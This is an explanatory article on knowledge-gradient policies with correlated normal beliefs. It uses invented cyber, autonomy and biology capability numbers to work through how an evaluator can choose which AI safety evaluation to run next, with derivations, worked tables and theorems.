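# Knowledge-gradient policies with correlated beliefs: choosing the next AI evaluation when one result informs many questions

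## The problem of choosing the next evaluation

A knowledge-gradient policy is a rule for choosing the next experiment when experiments are expensive, results are noisy and someone has to make a decision at the end. For each possible experiment, the user calculates how much the result would improve the decision on average, then runs the experiment with the largest improvement. Operations researchers developed the method in the 2000s, and later work applied it to drug discovery and materials science. People who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities face much the same problem.

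Suppose an evaluator has two weeks to test a new language model before its developer decides how to release it. The evaluator is uncertain how well the model can carry out cyberattacks, work for long stretches without supervision (autonomy), and help someone make a biological weapon. For each ability, the developer has set a threshold above which it would add safeguards. How far the model is above or below a threshold is an evaluation question, an unknown quantity that a test should reveal. The evaluator has several tests to choose from but time for only a few.

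The choice of evaluation can matter a great deal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations of this kind, even though test conditions differ from real use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists adding technical safeguards, restricting access, delaying a release and investigating further among these decisions. It also cautions that a capability score is not a measure of risk.

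Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, which raises the question of how much testing a regulator may demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) list compute, time, human work and intrusion into a provider's business among the burdens of testing. They suggest starting with less burdensome tests and moving to more demanding ones if the first results are inconclusive or worrying. In their example, a regulator assessing whether a model can discover software vulnerabilities could first require HonestCyberEval. This test points the model to the relevant code, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of risk. The regulator would require the more realistic BountyBench, or the larger and apparently most expensive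 CyberGym, only if there were stronger signs of risk.

That ladder orders the tests for one risk. It doesn't help decide whether to spend the next day of work on cyberattacks or biology, and Mougan and colleagues regard even comparing two tests for the same risk as an open problem. They doubt that any single metric can capture how informative a test is. The knowledge gradient does produce a single number for every test, but only after somebody has written down the decision and assigned a numerical penalty to each kind of mistake. Setting those penalties still requires the judgement that Mougan and colleagues ask for.

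### Beliefs, variance and correlation

A belief here is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. It is called the prior before a test and the posterior afterward. Most of the theory uses normal distributions, or bell curves, because a mean and a variance describe each one completely. The mean is the best estimate. The variance is the average squared distance of the true value from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the quantity.

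In this invented example, each capability is scored in points, with its threshold at zero. The evaluator's prior on each of the three questions has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 points). The model therefore has about a 40% probability of being above each threshold.

A test result is the true value plus a random error. The error can arise, for instance, because a test has a limited number of tasks or because the model answers differently from one run to the next. We call the variance of this error the measurement noise. We assume it is 5 for the cyber and autonomy tests and 2.25 for the biology test, so the biology test is the most precise.

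The evaluator also has beliefs about how the questions are related. Covariance measures this as the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when a high value of one tends to go with a high value of the other. The covariance matrix is a table of these numbers, with the variances on the diagonal.

| | Cyber | Autonomy | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 4 | 3 | 1 |
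| Autonomy | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Biology | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Dividing a covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. Here it is 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75 between cyber and autonomy, and 0.25 between biology and each of the other two. The correlation of 0.75 could arise because cyber and autonomy both depend on general programming ability, even if skill at hacking does not cause autonomy.

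With these beliefs, a surprisingly high cyber result should also raise the evaluator's estimate for autonomy, and a short formula gives the size of the increase. The spillover is this change in the belief about a question the test did not measure.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much seeing a result before deciding is expected to improve the decision. For example, suppose the cyber question has a yes-or-no answer, and the model has a 40% probability of being above the threshold. Releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards causes a loss of 100 units, while adding safeguards causes a loss of 50 units whether or not the model needs them. Without a test, the expected loss is 40 units without safeguards and 50 with them, so the developer releases the model without safeguards.

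Now add a test that gives a positive result for 90% of models above the threshold and for 10% of models below it.

- The result is positive with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The probability of danger rises to about 86%, and the developer pays 50 for safeguards.
- The result is negative with probability 0.58. The probability of danger falls to about 7%, and the developer releases at an expected cost of about 6.9.

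The expected cost with the test is 0.42 × 50 + 0.58 × 6.9, or 25. Without the test it was 40, so the value of information is 15 units. If the test costs more than that, the developer should decide without it. Krause and Guestrin (2014) make the same point about medical diagnosis in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*. A doctor should stop testing when the cost of a further test exceeds its value whatever the outcome.

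Suppose next that safeguards cost only 5 units. The developer would add them without a test, and would still add them after a negative result, since 6.9 is more than 5. The value of information is now zero, even though the test changes the probability of danger as much as before. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) makes this distinction between the knowledge gradient and mutual information, which measures how well an observation separates the possible states of the world, regardless of the consequences of a mistake about them.

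The calculation also depends on who makes the decision. An evaluator often hands the results to a developer or a regulator, who has their own way of deciding. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) models a cautious decision maker who accepts a candidate only if its estimate exceeds a threshold that rises with the remaining uncertainty. An ordinary knowledge-gradient policy scores each measurement as if the candidate with the highest estimate will be chosen, whereas the modified policy uses the choice the cautious decision maker will make.

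### Why the best sequence is out of reach

An evaluator with several tests to run needs a policy, which is a rule that gives the next test for every belief the evaluator might hold. A fixed list of tests is also a policy, but it ignores the results along the way. Krause and Guestrin call a policy that uses those results a conditional plan, and they call the problem of choosing a fixed list subset selection.

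Ideally, one would compute the policy that gives the best expected decision at the end, but this is difficult because there are so many possible histories. Suppose there are three tests, each with two possible results, and ten rounds of testing. Each round multiplies the number of histories by six, giving 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A conditional plan must specify a test at 1,023 points, so there are 3¹⁰²³ possible plans, a number with 489 digits.

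Dynamic programming avoids listing all of these. It works backwards from the last test and needs only the value of each belief that the evaluator could reach. But there are far too many beliefs as well. Describing a normal belief about 20 questions takes 20 means, 20 variances and 190 covariances, and the means can take any value.

Krause and Guestrin show that clever bookkeeping cannot remove the difficulty in general. They found efficient exact methods for chains, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours, as with one temperature sensor read over time. But for discrete variables in a polytree, a network with at most one path between any two variables, they proved that choosing the best set of observations belongs to a class of problems believed to be much harder than NP-complete ones. Even computing the value of a given set of observations is hard in some very simple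 networks. Scheduling several correlated sensors is, in their words, "wildly intractable". Their proofs do not cover normal beliefs, but the number of possible histories still explodes in the normal case.

### Looking one test ahead

The knowledge gradient avoids this by treating the next test as the last. For each available test, the evaluator computes the value of information as if the developer were to decide immediately afterwards. The evaluator runs the test with the highest value, updates the belief on the result and repeats the calculation. Later choices therefore respond to earlier results, even though each calculation looks only one test ahead. The word "gradient" refers to how much one more piece of knowledge increases the value of the decision.

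Choosing each test as if it were the last is optimal when only one test remains, but it can go wrong earlier. If the cost of safeguards in the cyber example is raised to 90 units, the developer still releases after one positive result, because the probability of danger is 86% and the expected cost of release is about 86 units. One test therefore can't change the decision and has no value. Two positive results from tests with independent errors would raise the probability to about 98% and change the decision, so the pair is worth 2.7 units. An evaluator who looks only one test ahead would miss this value and may never start testing.

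The method's inventors knew about this weakness. A 2010 paper by Peter Frazier and Warren Powell describes it and offers a remedy, which is to compute the value of repeating a test several times, divide by the number of repetitions, and use the highest ratio. In the example, this gives a value of 1.35 units per test instead of nothing. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* adopts the remedy because a single measurement is rarely enough for a candidate to meet a cautious person's threshold.

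Krause and Guestrin warn more generally that choosing observations one at a time carries no performance guarantee. Any case for the knowledge gradient has to rest on theorems about particular belief models and on trials, and it also depends on the kind of problem. Powell, in *The Knowledge Gradient*, recommends the method for expensive experiments, where making full use of prior knowledge is worthwhile. For inexpensive, frequent choices, such as which product to show a shopper, Powell notes that simpler rules have been popular. These rules add an uncertainty bonus to each option's estimate, and the user has to tune its size.

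### From independent to correlated beliefs

The one-step idea predates the name "knowledge gradient". In the 1970s Jonas Močkus used Bayesian methods to search for the highest or lowest point of an unknown function over a continuous domain, where the next observation can be at any point. He presented the approach at a conference in Novosibirsk in *On bayesian methods for seeking the extremum* (Močkus, 1975), and related papers in Russian date from 1972. This work led to expected improvement, a rule that scores an option by how much, on average, its true value might exceed the best current estimate.

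Statisticians came to the idea from ranking and selection, the problem of finding the best of several options from noisy samples. Gupta and Miescke (1996), in *Bayesian look ahead one-stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population*, studied how to pick the population with the largest mean from normal populations with unknown means and a common, known variance. The loss grew linearly with the gap between the largest mean and the chosen population's mean. Their priors were independent, so sampling one population didn't change the estimates for the others.

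Frazier, Powell and Savas Dayanik named the knowledge gradient in 2008 and worked out its first theory, again for independent beliefs. Their 2009 paper, *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs*, dropped the assumption of independence. It won a Test of Time award in 2025 from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Powell believes its policy was the first to explicitly account for correlations between beliefs about different options. As a coauthor he is not a neutral judge, but the step was large. Later extensions covered options that share attributes, continuous ranges of options and experiments that run in batches.

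*Delightful Exploration* (2026) proves that, with independent beliefs, an option's knowledge gradient can never exceed its expected improvement, so an option with no chance of being the best is not worth testing. The proof fails for correlated beliefs, because testing such an option can change the estimates of the promising ones, and may even be the best test to run.

### Correlated truths and correlated errors

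Test results can be correlated for two reasons, and the method exploits only the first. The first is that the true values may be correlated. Models that are good at cyberattacks may also tend to be good at autonomous work, so a result on one question is evidence about the other. The second is that the measurement errors may be correlated, for example when the evaluator runs both tests with the same poor prompts and the model does worse than it could on each. Both scores are then low, but neither reveals much about what the model can do.

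The standard knowledge gradient assumes that the errors of different tests are independent. In the example with safeguards at 90 units, the second positive result was useful only because its error was independent of the first one's. If the two tests always err together, a second positive result adds no information, the probability of danger stays at 86%, and the pair of tests is worth nothing.

Scores from earlier models do not separate the two on their own. As long as errors are unrelated to true values, the covariance between two sets of scores is the sum of two parts:

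covariance of scores = covariance of true values + covariance of errors.

If cyber and autonomy scores have an observed covariance of 3, all of it could come from the true capabilities, or 1 could come from the capabilities and 2 from measurement error. An evaluator who ignores the error in the second case will move the autonomy estimate much too far after a cyber result and overestimate the cyber test's usefulness.

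Suppose, though, that the covariances in the table above are right and the developer will decide on each safeguard separately. If we judge each test only by the question it measures, the biology test should come first, because all three priors are equally uncertain and its result is the most precise. The cyber test is noisier, but it also bears strongly on autonomy. When should an evaluator choose a test because of what it reveals about questions it does not measure?

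## How one test result changes beliefs about other questions

Spillover can justify a test only if the result can change the estimates for other questions. If beliefs are normally distributed, an evaluator can use a short formula to calculate the size of that change before running the test.

### The normal model

Let θᵢ be the true answer to question i. The evaluator's belief about all the answers is a multivariate normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, where Σᵢⱼ is the covariance between the answers to questions i and j, and Σᵢᵢ is the variance of the answer to question i. The belief about any single answer, or any weighted sum of answers, is therefore also normal.

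Σ has to give every weighted sum a variance of zero or more, because a variance can't be negative. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (Frazier and Wang, 2015) requires this of any prior covariance, but an evaluator who fills in Σ by hand can easily break the rule. For example, if cyber capability has a correlation of 0.9 with both autonomy and software engineering, the correlation between those two has to be at least 0.62.

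A test of question x returns a score y, which equals θₓ plus a normal error with mean zero. We assume that the evaluator knows the measurement noise, λ. The errors are independent of the true capabilities and, as before, of one another.

### From a score to a new belief

After seeing y, the evaluator changes every mean and every covariance as follows:

new μᵢ = μᵢ + Σᵢₓ (y − μₓ) / (λ + Σₓₓ)

new Σᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ − Σᵢₓ Σⱼₓ / (λ + Σₓₓ)

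The surprise, y − μₓ, is how far the score lies from what the evaluator expected. Its variance is λ + Σₓₓ, where λ comes from measurement error and Σₓₓ from error in the estimate. The evaluator multiplies the surprise by kᵢ = Σᵢₓ / (λ + Σₓₓ), which is the slope of the regression line that predicts θᵢ from y. For the tested question this slope is between 0 and 1, so the new estimate falls between the old one and the score. For other questions the slope can be negative.

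The formulas follow from splitting each unknown into a part that tracks the score and a remainder:

θᵢ = μᵢ + kᵢ (y − μₓ) + rᵢ

The covariance between θᵢ and y is Σᵢₓ, since the error in y is independent of θᵢ. The covariance between the remainder rᵢ and y is therefore Σᵢₓ − kᵢ (λ + Σₓₓ), which is zero because kᵢ = Σᵢₓ / (λ + Σₓₓ). Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the score gives no information about the remainders. Once the evaluator has seen y, the middle term is a known number, and only rᵢ, which has mean zero, is still uncertain. That gives the first formula, and the covariances of the remainders give the second.

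Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, write the same update in terms of precision, the inverse of variance. In that form, testing question x adds 1/λ to one diagonal entry of the inverse of Σ. The order of additions doesn't matter, so the same tests with the same scores lead to the same belief in any order. This depends on the errors being independent. Frazier and Wang give a laboratory example where they are not, in which several material samples are annealed together and a drift in temperature affects them all.

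The calculation takes little computing power. In *Optimal Learning*, Powell and Ryzhov (2018) put the practical limit at roughly 100,000 options, where the covariance matrix Σ no longer fits in a computer's memory. An evaluator with a few dozen risk questions will have far more trouble choosing the entries of Σ than doing the calculation, whether the entries come from earlier models' scores or from a view about shared causes.

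### Three risk questions

This example uses simpler invented numbers than the earlier table. Q1 is cyber offence, Q2 is automating AI research and Q3 is biology. The thresholds are again zero, but capabilities are now in standard units. All three means are 0, and the variances are 1 for Q1 and Q2 and 1.44 for Q3. The correlation between Q1 and Q2 is 0.8, and Q3 is uncorrelated with both. Every test has λ = 1.

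Suppose the evaluator tests Q1 and gets a score of +1. The surprise is 1 and λ + Σ₁₁ is 2, so the estimate for Q1 rises by 1/2 and the estimate for Q2 by 0.8/2. The variance of Q1 falls by 1²/2 and that of Q2 by 0.8²/2. Q3 has no covariance with Q1, so its estimate and variance do not change.

| | Q1: cyber offence | Q2: AI research | Q3: biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean after | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
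| Variance before | 1 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Variance after | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Chance of being over the threshold, before | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of being over the threshold, after | 76% | 69% | 50% |

So the evaluator now gives a 69% chance that the model is over the AI research threshold, without having run any AI research tasks.

The covariance between Q1 and Q2 also drops, from 0.8 to 0.4, and their correlation drops from 0.8 to about 0.69. A second cyber test would therefore reduce uncertainty about AI research less than the first did, lowering the variance of Q2 from 0.68 to about 0.57. No number of further cyber tests could bring it below 0.36. Frazier and Wang show that learning one quantity exactly removes a share of another's variance equal to their squared correlation, here 0.64, which leaves 0.36. If the correlation were 0.5, perfect knowledge of cyber capability would still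 leave 75% of the variance of Q2.

A test result changes the estimate for another question according to the covariance between the two questions. The evaluator's uncertainty about the other question does not by itself determine the size of the change. Powell and Ryzhov work through a case with three options, whose variances are 12, 7 and 15. The third option has a covariance of 3 with the first and 4 with the second. They measure the third, with λ = 9, and get a result 3 below expectation. The estimate for the first option falls by 0.375 and the estimate for the second by 0.5, even though the first was more uncertain.

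### Why the score does not affect the remaining uncertainty

The formula for the new covariances does not include the score y, so the evaluator could have filled in the "variance after" row before running the test. A score of +5 on Q1 would have moved its estimate to 2.5, but its variance would still have been 0.5. This is because all the uncertainty left after the test comes from the remainders in the derivation, and they are independent of the score.

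Because the variances do not depend on the scores, an evaluator who only wanted small variances could choose all the tests in advance and would gain nothing by adapting to results. Powell and Ryzhov point out that much of the classical work on experimental design uses this property to fix a series of experiments before the first observation. Under this model, adapting helps because the release decision also depends on the means, which do change with the scores.

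The formula leaves the evaluator as confident after a score of +5 as after a score of +1, because it treats λ as known. This is odd, since the evaluator expected a score near 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and most people would start to doubt the test after a result 3.5 standard deviations out. Powell and Ryzhov also give a model for a single question in which the noise is unknown and the evaluator learns about it from the same scores. Suppose the evaluator initially expects a noise variance of 1, with a gamma distribution of shape 2 and rate 1 for the test's precision, and the prior variance of Q1 is again 1. The variance of Q1 then falls to about 0.42 after a score of +1 but rises to about 2.4 after a score of +5. Pass rates break the assumption of known noise in a different way, because their noise depends on the true rate.

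The formula for updating the means is useful even without a normal distribution. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, uses essentially the same formula to predict a language model's scores on benchmarks nobody has run it on, even though statistical tests reject normality for most of those benchmarks. This is justified because, given the right means and covariances, the formula has the smallest expected squared error of any linear predictor, whatever the shape of the distribution. Without normality, however, the uncertainty left after a test can depend on the score, which a normal belief cannot represent. For example, if weak models fail at everything while strong models each have their own strengths, a high cyber score should leave the evaluator less sure about biology than a low one would. A normal belief is attractive because the posterior has an exact formula, which is also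 why *BayesAME* (2026), a method for testing language models on part of a benchmark, uses a normal prior by default.

### The predictive shift

Before running a test, the evaluator doesn't know the score but does know how widely it could vary. The surprise has a standard deviation of √(λ + Σₓₓ). Dividing the surprise by this number gives a standard normal variable Z, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the update becomes

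new μᵢ = μᵢ + σ̃ᵢ(x) Z, where σ̃ᵢ(x) = Σᵢₓ / √(λ + Σₓₓ).

The quantity σ̃ᵢ(x) is the predictive shift. Its size is the standard deviation, seen before the test, of the change that a test of x will make to the estimate for question i. Its sign gives the direction in which that estimate moves when the score is higher than expected. For the three invented questions the predictive shifts are:

| Test | Shift in Q1 | Shift in Q2 | Shift in Q3 |
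|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0 |
| AI research | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Biology | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |

The score of +1 on the cyber test corresponds to a Z of 0.71, and multiplying the first row by 0.71 gives the same changes as before: 0.5, 0.4 and 0.

There is only one Z for the whole row. Powell and Ryzhov stress that one experiment may change the belief about every option, but all of the randomness comes from a single number. A cyber test can only raise the estimates for cyber and AI research together or lower them together. To calculate what a test is worth, the evaluator therefore averages over one normal variable, however many questions there are.

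Since Z has mean zero, the expected change in every estimate is zero. Wang and Powell use this to prove that the knowledge gradient is never negative. It is also a way to check the prior, because a developer who expects the next test to lower the risk estimate should already have a lower estimate.

Squaring a predictive shift gives the variance that the test removes. The cyber test's predictive shift for Q2 is 0.57, and 0.57² is 0.32, so the variance for Q2 falls from 1 to 0.68. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the same relation for a single unknown, where the variance of the future estimate equals the prior variance minus the posterior variance. A large predictive shift therefore requires substantial initial uncertainty and a test precise enough to remove some of it.

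An indirect test can have a larger predictive shift than a direct one. Suppose the AI research test consists of a handful of long, expensive tasks, so that its noise is 5 instead of 1. Its predictive shift for Q2 drops from 0.71 to 1/√6, or 0.41, while the cyber test's shift for Q2 is still 0.57. The evaluator would then learn more about AI research from the cyber test. With these covariances, this is true whenever the noise of the AI research test exceeds about 2.1.

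### Tests that measure a mix of questions

Some tests draw on several capabilities. An agent might have to break into a server and then use it to train a small model, so its score would reflect both cyber offence and AI research. Let a be a list of weights, one for each question, and write a'θ for the weighted sum a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃. The test returns a'θ plus an error of variance λ.

The derivation goes through as before. The covariance between θᵢ and the score is now the i-th entry of Σa, the product of the covariance matrix and the weights, and the variance of the score is λ + a'Σa. The update and the predictive shift are

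new μ = μ + Σa (y − a'μ) / (λ + a'Σa)

σ̃(a) = Σa / √(λ + a'Σa)

Putting a weight of 1 on one question and 0 on the rest gives the earlier formulas. *The Knowledge Gradient Policy Using A Sparse Additive Belief Model* (Li, Liu and Powell, 2015) gives the same recursion for options whose values are weighted sums of a smaller set of unknown coefficients. Powell and Ryzhov apply it to drug discovery, where a chemist can attach various chemical groups at five sites on a base molecule. There are about 87,000 possible compounds, but if each group contributes separately, 51 coefficients describe them all. Testing one compound measures a sum of contributions, so it changes the estimate for every other compound that shares a group.

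In the risk example, a test that weights cyber offence and AI research at one half each has a predictive shift of 0.65 for both. That is slightly less than the cyber test's shift for cyber offence (0.71) and slightly more than its shift for AI research (0.57).

A test that mixes two unrelated questions makes beliefs about them correlated. Suppose a test puts a weight of one half on cyber offence and one half on biology. The two start out uncorrelated, but after the test their covariance is about −0.22, whatever the score. The evaluator now knows more about the sum of the two capabilities than about how it divides between them. A later test of cyber offence alone therefore also changes the biology estimate. If its score is lower than expected, the evaluator attributes more of the mixed score to biology and raises that estimate.

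A weighted sum also assumes that strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. This is reasonable for a test that combines scores from separate cyber and biology tasks. It is less reasonable when the model has to break into a server before it can train anything there, because a model without the cyber skill will score zero however good it is at AI research.

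## The knowledge gradient when one option must be chosen

The predictive shifts show how far a test may move each estimate, but the test's value depends on the decision to be made. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik's 2009 paper addressed ranking and selection, where the goal is to pick, after the last test, the option with the highest true value.

The three risk questions become such a problem if the developer has staff to build safeguards in only one area and wants to choose the area where the model is most capable relative to the threshold. Each area is an option, and its value is the model's true capability there.

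### What one more test is worth

If the developer chose today, the best choice would be the area with the highest mean, max_i μ_i. A test of question x will change each mean to μ_i + σ̃_i(x)Z, where Z is a standard normal variable, and the developer will then choose the highest of the new means. The knowledge gradient is the average improvement:

KG(x) = E[max_i (μ_i + σ̃_i(x) Z)] − max_i μ_i

The expected change in each estimate is zero, so the whole gain comes from the developer being able to choose after seeing the result. If the same area would have the highest estimate for every value of Z, the test has no value.

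All three means start at zero. A cyber test has predictive shifts of 0.71 for cyber, 0.57 for AI research and 0 for biology. After a better-than-expected score, cyber has the highest estimate, at 0.71Z. After a worse one, the estimates for cyber and AI research fall below zero, so the developer chooses biology, which stays at zero. The average of Z, counting negative values as zero, is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so the cyber test is worth 0.707 × 0.399 = 0.282. The AI research test is worth the same. The biology test has a predictive shift of 0.92 and is worth 0.368, so the evaluator should run it first. On average, the area the developer chooses after the biology test will be 0.368 units more capable than the area chosen without it.

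The strong correlation between cyber and AI research does not increase the value of the cyber test here, which would still be 0.282 with no correlation. A high cyber score also raises the estimate for AI research, but the cyber estimate remains higher. If biology were not an option, the correlation would reduce the test's value to 0.056, a fifth of its value for uncorrelated questions. A cyber result would then move both remaining estimates by similar amounts and give little information about which is higher.

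After a bad cyber score, the developer chooses biology even though nobody has tested it. Under the knowledge gradient, the final choice can be an option that nobody has measured. *Note from the Editor* in INFORMS Journal on Computing, which carries a retrospective by Frazier, Powell and Dayanik on their award-winning paper, gives this as the difference from the widely used expected-improvement method. If measurements are exact, this is the main difference between the two rules, so the gain over expected improvement should usually be small. If measurements are noisy, expected improvement also lacks a clear reference point, because the evaluator doesn't know the true value of even the options already tested.

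### Computing it with straight lines

When the means differ, the average is harder to see, but the problem can be drawn as a graph with Z on the horizontal axis. The new estimate for each option is a straight line with height a_i = μ_i at Z = 0 and slope b_i = σ̃_i(x). For any value of Z, the developer will choose the option whose line is highest. The algorithm in the 2009 paper finds which lines are ever highest and the values of Z at which the highest line changes.

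1. Sort the lines by slope, from lowest to highest. If two lines have the same slope, keep only the higher one.
2. Add the lines one at a time in that order. Each new line is steeper than those before it, so it must be highest once Z is large enough. Compute where it crosses the last line kept.
3. If this crossing is at or to the left of the point where the last line kept had itself taken the lead, that line is never highest on its own. Drop it, and compute where the new line crosses the one before.
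4. Renumber the lines that remain. Lines i and i + 1 cross at c_i = (a_i − a_{i+1}) / (b_{i+1} − b_i).
5. Add up (b_{i+1} − b_i) f(−|c_i|) over all the crossings, where f(z) = φ(z) + zΦ(z). Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(z) is the probability that Z is below z.

The last step follows from tracing the upper edge of the graph outward from Z = 0, where today's favourite leads. At each crossing c to the right, the slope increases by b_{i+1} − b_i, so when Z is above c the developer gains (b_{i+1} − b_i)(Z − c) over staying on the previous line. The average of Z − c, counted as zero when Z is below c, is φ(c) − cΦ(−c), which is f(−c). Crossings to the left are the mirror image. The favourite's own line contributes no gain on average, since Z averages zero.

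The function f falls quickly, from 0.399 at 0 to 0.083 at −1, 0.0085 at −2 and 0.0004 at −3. A test that could change the decision only with a result three standard deviations from expectation is therefore worth almost nothing, unless its predictive shifts are very large.

If beliefs are independent, only the tested option has a sloping line, and the best of the others is a flat line at some height m. There is one crossing, and the sum reduces to

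KG(x) = σ̃_x(x) f(−|μ_x − m| / σ̃_x(x)).

Computing this for all M options takes time proportional to M, written O(M). With correlated beliefs, every test can tilt every line. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik show in *Online Supplement to "The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs"* that the pass through the sorted lines still takes only O(M) steps, because the algorithm adds each line once and removes it at most once. Sorting takes O(M log M), and the evaluator must repeat the work for each of the M possible tests, so the total is O(M² log M). A laptop does this in an instant for a few dozen risk areas. Computing time matters for searches over thousands of designs, particularly when each experiment is quick.

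### Three rounds of testing

The table gives the value of each test over three rounds in the risk example. In the first round the evaluator tests biology and gets a score of +1, which raises the biology estimate to 0.59. In the second round the cyber and AI research tests tie. The evaluator picks cyber and again gets a score of +1, and the estimates are then 0.5 for cyber, 0.4 for AI research and 0.59 for biology.

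| Value of a test of | At the start | After biology scores +1 | After cyber also scores +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 0.282 | 0.080 | 0.122 |
| AI research | 0.282 | 0.080 | 0.129 |
| Biology | 0.368 | 0.023 | 0.145 |

The algorithm drops one line in the second column. For a cyber test, biology is flat at 0.59, AI research is 0.57Z and cyber is 0.71Z. Cyber crosses biology at Z = 0.83, while AI research doesn't reach 0.59 until Z is about 1.04. AI research is therefore never highest, so only the crossing at 0.83 matters, and the test is worth 0.707 × f(−0.83), or 0.080.

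In the third round, all three lines matter for a test of AI research. In order of increasing slope, they are 0.59 for biology, 0.5 + 0.31Z for cyber and 0.4 + 0.52Z for AI research. Biology is highest until Z reaches 0.29, cyber from there to 0.46, and AI research after that. The two crossings contribute 0.0833 and 0.0453, for a total of 0.129.

There is a 6% chance that the AI research test gives a score in the middle range, between about 0.78 and 1.00, which would lead the developer to put the safeguards in cyber. Such a score raises the estimate for cyber above biology's by spillover, but doesn't raise the estimate for AI research above cyber's. An evaluator who looked only at what the test shows about AI research would miss this part of its value.

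The value of a cyber test also rises from 0.080 to 0.122 after the evaluator runs one. The first result reduced the uncertainty about cyber, which alone would make another test less useful, but it also brought the cyber estimate close to the leader's. A small change in the estimates is most likely to change the choice when they are nearly tied. Powell and colleagues' policy therefore selects biology again in the third round, although a second biology test was worth only 0.023 a round earlier.

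### How it performed in trials

Frazier, Powell and Simão soon applied the algorithm in *Simulation Model Calibration with Correlated Knowledge-Gradients*, where they tuned a simulation to match historical data and each run took about twelve hours of processor time. The policy found a good set of parameters among a thousand candidates. The output was noisy, and its behaviour also changed over time (it was non-stationary), which doesn't fit the basic model's assumption of independent errors around a fixed true value. This is one application by the method's own inventors, but evaluators also face slow and noisy runs.

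Correlations can improve a policy both when it updates beliefs and when it chooses the next test. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) partly separates these two effects in simulations of bandit problems, where every trial of an option also earns a reward. All the policies in the reported results updated their beliefs with the true correlations, and all but one then chose as if the options were independent. Policies that also ignored correlations when updating did much worse in every case, so the paper omits their results. An evaluator with a simple rule for choosing tests can therefore still gain a lot from correlated updating. The paper also notes that correlations shrink as results come in (as the correlation between cyber and AI research did after a single test), and that ignoring them should hurt performance more when there are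 more options.

In the retrospective in INFORMS Journal on Computing, Frazier, Powell and Dayanik recall that they began with the one-step rule as an approximation to the full dynamic programme. They were surprised that "looking only one step ahead can produce an extremely effective method". The theorems only partly explain why it works so well.

### What the theorems guarantee

The knowledge gradient is optimal when one test remains, because it chooses each test as if it were the last. Frazier and colleagues also prove that the policy finds the best option if the number of tests grows without limit.

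The second result is not obvious, because a rule that looks only one test ahead could conceivably keep testing a few promising options forever and never test the best one. The proof rules this out in four steps.

- The evaluator's beliefs settle down to a limit as results accumulate.
- Testing the same option without end reveals its true value, so the worth of testing it again shrinks to zero.
- If some other test still had a positive worth in the limit, it would eventually beat the tests whose worth had shrunk, and the policy would choose it. So in the limit no test has any worth left.
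- If no test has any worth, every line on the graph must have the same slope for every test. Whatever uncertainty remains then shifts all the options up or down together, which makes no difference to which is best.

Correlation changes the third and fourth steps, because an evaluator may learn an option's value without ever testing it if that option is perfectly correlated with others. The 2008 proof for independent beliefs therefore does not apply unchanged.

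Frazier and colleagues call convergence little evidence of efficiency when the number of tests is limited. Testing every option equally often also finds the best one eventually, but it can be very wasteful. They treat convergence as a minimum requirement, though a respectable method can fail it. Powell reports that he and Frazier later proved that interval estimation, a popular uncertainty-bonus rule, does not always find the best option.

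The inventors also show that, apart from how it breaks ties, the knowledge gradient is the only stationary policy that is optimal both with one test left and in the limit. A stationary policy applies the same rule however many tests remain. The more important part of this result is that the rule converges. Uniqueness follows easily, because any stationary policy that is optimal for the last test must use the knowledge gradient's rule for that test, and so for every other.

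Between one test and infinitely many, there is a bound on how much worse the policy can be than the best possible one. It rests on the fact that a single test is worth the most when all the estimates are tied. Its value can then be at most 0.399 times the spread, meaning the gap between the highest and the lowest predictive shift for that test. An ideal policy with N tests can therefore do no better than the value of one well-chosen test plus a ceiling of this kind for each of the other N − 1. The knowledge gradient with N tests does at least as well on average as it does with one. The difference between the two policies is the bound, Theorem 5 of the 2009 paper:

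loss ≤ (1/√(2π)) × max (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_{N−1})

Here s_k is the largest spread that any test could have after any sequence of k tests.

In the risk example, a sequence that never tests biology leaves the biology test with its full spread of 0.92, so each additional test adds 0.368 to the bound. The bound limits the loss to 0.37 with two tests and 1.10 with four. But perfect knowledge of all three capabilities would be worth only 0.75, and the policy gets 0.368 from its first test, so the loss can never exceed 0.38. The bound therefore barely improves on that limit for two tests and adds nothing for three or more.

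Wang and Powell look for a better guarantee for a limited number of tests. Their approach relies on diminishing returns, a condition under which choosing greedily gets a fixed share of the best possible value. Not every problem meets this condition, and problems with noisy tests often don't.

All these guarantees are also averages under the evaluator's own prior, so a policy that is optimal for the last test under that prior can still choose poorly if the prior's covariance matrix is badly wrong.

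### When looking one test ahead fails

Suppose the developer knows that cyber capability is 0, while the biology estimate is −1 with a variance of 1. The only biology test is very noisy, with λ = 9. The table shows the value of committing to run the test a given number of times before deciding.

| Number of tests | Value of all of them together |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 0.012 |
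| 10 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 0.061 |

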